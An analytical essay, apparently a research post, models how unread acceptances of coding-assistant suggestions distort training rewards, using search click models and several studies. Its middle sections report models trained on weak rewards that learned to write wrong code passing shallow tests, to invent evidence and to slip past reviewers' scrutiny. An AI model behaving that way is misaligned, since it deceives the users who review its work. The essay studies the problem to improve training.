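Suppose an assistant shows the line `return sum(values) / len(values)` to 100 programmers, and 70 of them examine it. Many of the 70 work with lists that can be empty, so only 40% endorse the line, giving 28 acceptances. Of the 30 who don't examine it, 60% press Tab, adding 18 more (deferred acceptances count as unexamined). The log records 46 acceptances, and 18 of them (39%) are no evidence that anyone approved of the code. It also records 54 rejections, 12 of them from people who never examined the line.

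People who look at code can still approve it when it is wrong. Kaufman and Murali's participants approved 73.9% of the correct assertions and 51% of the wrong ones. On code this hard to judge, *q* would differ by only 23 percentage points between right and wrong code, and any unread decisions would shrink that gap further.

Researchers who study search engines worked out models of this kind first. Search companies want to learn from clicks which results people find relevant, but people mostly look at the top of the page, so a good result in eighth place gets few clicks. Under the examination hypothesis, a person clicks on a result only if they look at it and judge it relevant. The chance of a click is therefore the chance of looking multiplied by the chance of approving, which is the model above with *d* set to zero.

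People also click on some results because they trust the search engine to put good ones at the top. *Unifying Online and Counterfactual Learning to Rank* (2020) calls this trust bias. *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work* (Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke, 2020) shows that when both effects are present, the chance of a click is *α* × relevance + *β*, where *α* and *β* depend on the position on the page. The coding model has the same form, with *e* as *α* and (1 − *e*)*d* as *β*.

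The behaviour behind the formula is different, though. In the search model, people click only on results they have looked at, and misplaced clicks come from misjudging them. But a programmer can press Tab to accept a suggestion without looking at it. The trust-bias model described clicks better than the simpler one when people searched their own stored files and emails, and *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) still builds on it. Nobody seems to have fitted the model to coding suggestions.

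### When unread decisions only blur the reward

Take two suggestions with the same *e* and the same *d*. The unexamined part, (1 − *e*)*d*, is identical for both, so it cancels when we subtract one acceptance rate from the other:

*a*₁ − *a*₂ = *e*(*q*₁ − *q*₂).

With *e* at 0.7 and *d* at 0.6, a suggestion that 40% of careful readers would endorse has an acceptance rate of 46%, and one that 30% would endorse has a rate of 39%. The better suggestion still has the higher rate, but the gap shrinks from ten points to seven.

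A smaller gap takes more data to detect, roughly 1/*e*² times as much, where *e* is the fraction of suggestions that programmers examine. If they examine half, a company needs about four times as many decisions to rank two suggestions with the same confidence. If they examine a fifth, it needs about 25 times as many. An assistant as widely used as Cursor's may produce enough decisions even for that. Defenders of training on acceptances often argue that the data are noisy but plentiful, and in this case they are right.

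The ranking also holds when programmers differ in how carefully they review suggestions, as long as careful and careless programmers see the same mix of suggestions. Unread acceptances by careless programmers then raise both models' acceptance rates equally, which is a good reason to assign users at random when comparing two models.

### When unread decisions change the ranking

The argument fails if programmers examine some suggestions more than others. Suppose suggestion A is a six-line refund calculation that most people stop to read, and suggestion B is a tidy one-liner that people tend to accept without reading.

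| | Suggestion A | Suggestion B |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsed by careful readers (*q*) | 40% | 30% |
| Chance that someone examines it (*e*) | 90% | 40% |
| Acceptance rate if *d* is 0.6 | 42% | 48% |
| Acceptance rate if *d* is 0.1 | 37% | 18% |

When programmers accept 60% of the suggestions they don't examine, the worse suggestion, B, gets a higher reward than A. A gets 42 points, 36 from careful endorsement and 6 from unread acceptances. B gets 48 points, 12 from careful endorsement and 36 from unread acceptances.

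When people accept only 10% of the suggestions they don't examine, perhaps because they are busy typing, the order is right but the gap is 19 points instead of ten. A low *d* can also reverse a ranking. If 50% of careful readers endorsed B, making it the better suggestion, its acceptance rate would be 26%, still well below A's 37%, because people type past it without reading it. Unread rejections therefore distort the reward too, penalising whatever code tends to appear while people are busy.

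More data would only make the company more confident in the wrong answer. With 100 showings of each suggestion and *d* at 0.6, B would come out ahead of A about 80% of the time, and with 1,000 showings, more than 99% of the time. Vardasbi and colleagues similarly point out that averaging over many clicks removes noise but not bias.

The formula also gives the size of the incentive. Acceptance rises by *e* points when *q* rises by one point, and by *d* − *q* points when *e* falls by one point, which is a gain whenever people accept the suggestion more readily unread than read. For code that only 10% of careful readers would endorse, with *d* at 0.6, each point of lost scrutiny adds half a point of acceptance. This can matter even if the model intends nothing, because training reinforces whatever features went with acceptance, and some of those features may raise acceptance by making people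 less likely to stop and read.

### What happens to a 25% threshold

Cursor's simplified reward teaches the model to show a suggestion when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. In terms of careful readers, the suggestion passes when

*q* > (0.25 − (1 − *e*)*d*) / *e*.

If programmers examine 70% of suggestions and accept 60% of the rest, unread acceptances contribute 18 percentage points to the acceptance rate. A suggestion then reaches the 25% it needs to pass if only 10% of those who examine it would endorse it. If programmers accept only 10% of what they don't examine, about 31% of those who examine it must endorse it. The table gives the required endorsement for other values of *e*.

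| Share of suggestions examined | Endorsement needed if *d* is 0.6 | Endorsement needed if *d* is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 21% | 27% |
| 70% | 10% | 31% |
| 50% | None | 40% |
| 30% | None | 60% |
| 10% | None | Impossible |

The threshold works as intended only if *d* is also 25%. If *d* is 60%, even code that no careful reader would endorse passes once programmers examine fewer than about 58% of suggestions. If *d* is 10%, the model learns to show nothing once they examine fewer than about one in six.

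This distortion arises even when *e* varies only between people or moments, if the model can recognise them from the context. A model that can detect when a user habitually presses Tab will learn to be less selective with that user, so the people who check least would see the worst suggestions.

A *d* of 0.6 is probably too high for a typical user of inline suggestions. Mozannar and colleagues used logs from 535 Microsoft programmers, who accepted 22.5% of suggestions overall. If the programmers examined 70% of suggestions and endorsed a fifth of those, that accounts for 14 percentage points. The remaining 8.5 points would have to come from the 30% they didn't examine, which makes *d* about 0.28, close to the harmless value. But this is an average, and acceptance in the labelled sessions differed widely between people and activities.

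### Code that looks right

If a programmer never looks at a suggestion, its appearance can't affect the decision, so accepting it can't reward code for looking good. A glance is more dangerous, because a programmer who checks only that the expected function names are present hasn't scrutinised the code but will still accept it more often when those names are there. In the model, *d* then depends on how the code looks, and training can raise acceptance by improving the code's appearance without fixing the fault.

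The best-known evidence that training on weak checks can do this comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained a small coding model on competition-style problems, but had too few human ratings to use as the reward. In a pilot study, people judging programs wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests each, so the researchers instead gave the model a reward of 1 if its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem, and 0 otherwise. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between different people's verdicts.

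Ten students with Python experience then judged programs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. They had ten minutes per program, could write and run their own tests, and earned more for correct verdicts. They approved the programs from after training 14.3 percentage points more often, although the share of correct programs barely changed. On problems that both versions got wrong, they approved 29.6% of the programs from before training and 47.9% of those from after.

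After the model was trained, students spent slightly longer on each program (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But its wrong programs now passed the three to five tests that a student would typically write, whereas earlier ones had tended to fail the first. The wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated branching, so students had to rely on tests instead of following the logic. When the researchers trained a model on the full set of tests (34 per problem on average), correctness improved and people mistook its wrong programs for correct ones far less often. The cause was therefore the weak reward, not reinforcement learning itself.

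In terms of the model above, *e* was close to 1 for everybody, and the training raised *q* for wrong code. This is worse than inattention, because persuading users to examine every suggestion wouldn't fix it. But the experiment doesn't show that training on live acceptances has the same effect. The coding reward was a fixed rule that involved no people, the model was very small by today's standards, and competition problems are harder to judge than most lines of code an assistant suggests.

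Wen and colleagues also trained models to answer questions about long passages, using rewards that did come from human judgement. One reward model learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two answers. After training, approval rose by 9.4 points with little gain in accuracy, and readers who had three minutes per answer approved 70.2% of wrong answers, up from 46.7%. The trained models had become better at inventing evidence and at arguing consistently for a wrong answer.

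In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had small language models attempt simulated shopping tasks by day and fine-tuned them each night on the attempts a judge had accepted. When the judge knew the true outcome, the average exam score rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. When the judge was a separate model that read the simulated users' reactions, three of five runs fell to between 0 and 3 after a single night, because the judge had mistaken one to three polite give-ups for praise. One user whose shopping had failed wrote, "thank you so much for trying to help me!"

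Across 97 runs, models that learned from a larger share of failed attempts tended to end up worse (a correlation of −0.81). Some of this effect must run in the other direction, since a collapsed model fails nearly everything and so has mostly failures to learn from. The runs also used very small models, simulated users and a method that imitates accepted attempts, and three bad decisions wouldn't determine the outcome for a company with millions of decisions per update. The comparison still shows that approval given without judging the result can make a model worse, as well as slow its learning.

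### Two suggestions at once

The order in which suggestions appear can affect which one programmers accept. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured this while ranking models. Its free VS Code extension shows completions from two models, one above the other. The user presses Tab to accept the top one, presses Shift+Tab to accept the bottom one, or keeps typing to refuse both. Over three months, 1,642 people cast 11,604 votes. The extension put the two completions in random order, so the top one was no better on average, but users chose it 86% of the time. If they had chosen only on the merits of the code, they would have chosen it about half the time.

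A rough calculation suggests that only 28% of people compared the two. This assumes that those who did chose each position equally often and that everybody else took the top one (half of 28% plus the other 72% makes the 86% who took the top one).

Chi and colleagues doubt that people were pressing Tab by reflex, because those who chose the top completion took a median of six seconds. The median for the bottom one was nine seconds. The more alike the two completions were, the longer people took to choose the bottom one, as you would expect if they were comparing the two. Choices of the top one showed no such pattern. The most likely explanation is that many people read the top completion, found it good enough and never read the other. Their votes are fair evidence that the code was acceptable, but no evidence that it was better than the alternative.

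Random order preserves the ranking of models, for the same reason that a constant *e* does, but it shrinks the differences between them. If 28% of voters compare the suggestions and a model wins 70% of those comparisons, it wins only about 56% of all votes, because the other votes split evenly. Chi and colleagues' published ratings imply that their top model would beat their bottom one about 55% of the time. That gap may be narrow partly because some voters didn't compare the suggestions.

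Speed seems to matter too, though the evidence conflicts. In Copilot Arena, users were less likely to choose either completion the longer the pair took to appear. In the company logs that Jiang and colleagues analysed, accepted suggestions tended to have longer generation times. Neither team assigned delays at random, and slow suggestions may mainly reach users who have stopped to wait, because those still typing have moved on.

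Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, came closest to separating examined from unexamined choices in programming. They kept only the Copilot Arena votes for the second completion, because people might accept the first without looking at the alternative. If the 86% figure holds, this discards about six votes in seven.

Weak evidence suggests that the filter works. On 30 of the remaining examples, the majority view of human reviewers matched the original user's choice 83.3% of the time. The match rate was 66.7% for requested code edits and 70% for chat answers, which the researchers did not filter this way. But the difference is only four or five examples, and the tasks were different.

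Mittal and colleagues used these votes to evaluate automated judges, not to train a coding model. No published study seems to have compared a model trained on examined acceptances with one trained on unexamined ones, so the size of the effect on a real assistant is unknown. A company with a few million logged decisions could run that experiment if it could tell the two kinds of acceptance apart, which is difficult.

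### Estimating the unread share with planted suggestions

A developer could estimate how often programmers accept suggestions unread by planting some that every careful reader would reject. Because *q* is zero for the planted suggestions, the share that programmers accept is an estimate of (1 − *e*)*d*, the unread acceptances that inflate every other suggestion's acceptance rate. In the invented example, programmers would accept 18% of the planted suggestions.

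Reweighting can't remove that 18%, so it has to be subtracted. A suggestion that no careful reader would endorse is still accepted 18% of the time, and multiplying 18% by a positive weight never gives zero. Vardasbi and colleagues prove the equivalent result for search, where no method that only reweights clicks can remove trust bias. Their correction subtracts *β* and then divides by *α*.

The division requires *e* on its own, but the acceptance rate for bad suggestions gives only the product (1 − *e*)*d*. A product of 18% could mean that programmers examine 70% of suggestions and accept 60% of the rest unread, or that they examine 40% and accept 30% of the rest unread. The developer could find *e* by also planting suggestions that every careful reader would want. In our example, programmers would accept 88% of those, 70% after reading them and 18% without reading them, so *e* is 88% − 18%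 = 70%. Correcting the averaging line's 46% then gives (0.46 − 0.18) / 0.7 = 0.40, the endorsement rate we started with.

In Anthropic's test, the testers approved 86.4% of the planted dangerous commands. If no careful reader would have approved one, then (1 − *e*)*d* is 0.864, and *e* is at most 13.6%. With *e* at 13.6%, a difference between two commands would appear in the approval log at about a seventh of its true size. People working on their own code probably examine more than the testers did. Hutchison and colleagues planted wrong lines, a case closer to Tab presses, but didn't publish the average acceptance rate that the calculation needs.

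The method assumes that careful readers always reject bad suggestions and accept good ones. If the planted errors were as hard to judge as Kaufman and Murali's assertions, and programmers examined 70% of suggestions (*e* = 0.7), they would accept about 54% of the wrong ones and 70% of the right ones. The developer would then conclude that they examine only 16%. Obvious errors avoid this problem, but people may catch them at a glance, which makes ordinary inattention look rarer than it is.

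It also assumes that programmers treat planted suggestions the same way as the ones under study. Correcting every suggestion with the same average can't fix a ranking. Subtracting 18% and dividing by 0.7 turns the earlier acceptance rates of A and B (42% and 48%) into 34% and 43%, so B, the worse suggestion, still scores higher. The developer would need separate estimates for long functions and short one-liners. *Mixture-Based Correction for Position and Trust Bias in Counterfactual Learning to Rank* (2021) shows that this kind of correction also stays biased in search when its parameters are wrong.

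Estimating an 18% rate to within two points takes about 1,400 planted suggestions for each kind of code, which is very few for a popular assistant. A tool could limit the harm to customers by removing each planted line as soon as the user accepts it and explaining why, though users would then start looking for planted lines.

### Giving more weight to decisions that somebody checked

A developer could look in the log for signs that the programmer checked a suggestion, and give those decisions more weight. For example, an acceptance might count in full if the programmer ran the tests on the new code within a few minutes, and very little if they never returned to it. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016) is the usual model for this in search. It weights each click according to how likely the person was to have seen the result.

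According to Vardasbi and colleagues, that kind of weighting requires that the model of behaviour is right, the chances of examination are known, and every item has some chance of being examined. The last condition is a serious one for code, because if nobody ever reads the debugging messages an assistant writes, no weighting can recover what people would think of them.

Visible checking is also selective, because people tend to check what they already doubt. If programmers run tests mainly on suggestions that look suspicious, the weighted data will contain too many of those and too few that look fine but are wrong. Visible behavior is also a poor sign of careful review. In the Clover experiment, the time that students spent on a suggestion was only weakly related to whether they caught planted errors. Even typing a suggestion out by hand wasn't a clear sign of approval, since students immediately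 changed the line in 53 of the 71 cases that Hutchison and colleagues recorded.

A machine-learning model could try to infer who was paying attention. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats a signal such as copying a chatbot's answer as the product of two hidden facts: whether the user liked the answer, and whether they were inclined to act on it. When a user doesn't copy an answer, the method estimates the probability that they liked it anyway. For coding assistants, this would reduce the distortion from some unread rejections, because typing past a suggestion would no longer count as certain dislike.

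However, the method has no equivalent of *d*. It counts every copy as certain approval, which is reasonable for copying because people rarely copy text they haven't looked at. Applied to Tab presses, it would treat all 18 unread acceptances of the averaging line as genuine approval. Wang and colleagues also tested it on simulated signals generated from existing ratings, so those signals were guaranteed to follow the pattern the method assumes.

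After the collapses, Kongsilp's project added a more direct filter by having the judge that read users' reactions first check whether each one was a clear verdict on the result. In a test on recorded reactions, the new version mistook 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints for success, compared with 15.8% for the old one, but it also recognised fewer real acceptances (59%, down from 70%).

Four of the five models trained with the stricter judge scored 53 to 60 after two weeks, close to the score of 63 for models trained on true outcomes. The fifth collapsed after one bad lesson. By day 60, the four had fallen to between 9 and 22, although their lessons were still clean. Kongsilp attributes the decline to too few lessons. A large company has far more data, but a strict filter could still leave it with very little for unusual languages or rare kinds of task.

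### Rewarding results instead of decisions

Automated tests give the same result whether or not anyone read the code. If a test calls the averaging function with an empty list, the faulty line fails, no matter how many people accepted it by pressing Tab. Relying on tests assumes that they cover what matters. In Wen and colleagues' experiment they didn't, and the model learned to satisfy two simple tests while its programs remained wrong. Tests also can't measure whether the programmer wanted the code, so a correct function that duplicates an existing one still passes.

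An automated judge might cover some of what tests miss, but Mittal and colleagues found that even the best of 13 judges matched programmers' choices only 6 to 18 percentage points more often than guessing, depending on the type of task. For inline completions, the judges gave too much weight to whether the code worked and too little to whether it was clear. Some of the disagreement could come from noise in the programmers' own choices.

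Asking for feedback on whole plans also reduces the attention problem, because users make fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than permission prompts, possibly because they read the plans. If so, *e* in the model is closer to 1 and the correction is small. But the developer has to assume that faults are visible in the plan. "Add a function that averages the measurements" is a good plan whether or not the function crashes on an empty list. One approval may also cover 50 edits, and a reward based on it would reinforce any bad edits along with the good ones.

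Waiting for the user's verdict on the finished task has the same weakness if the user can't see what went wrong. Kongsilp tested this with simulated customer service, in which an agent changed bookings and orders in a database but the customer saw only the conversation. The judge read the customers' reactions correctly, yet 80% of the lessons it chose were failures for which the customers had thanked the agent. Reading the conversation more closely wouldn't have helped those customers. A programmer who approves an agent's work based on its summary is in much the same position.
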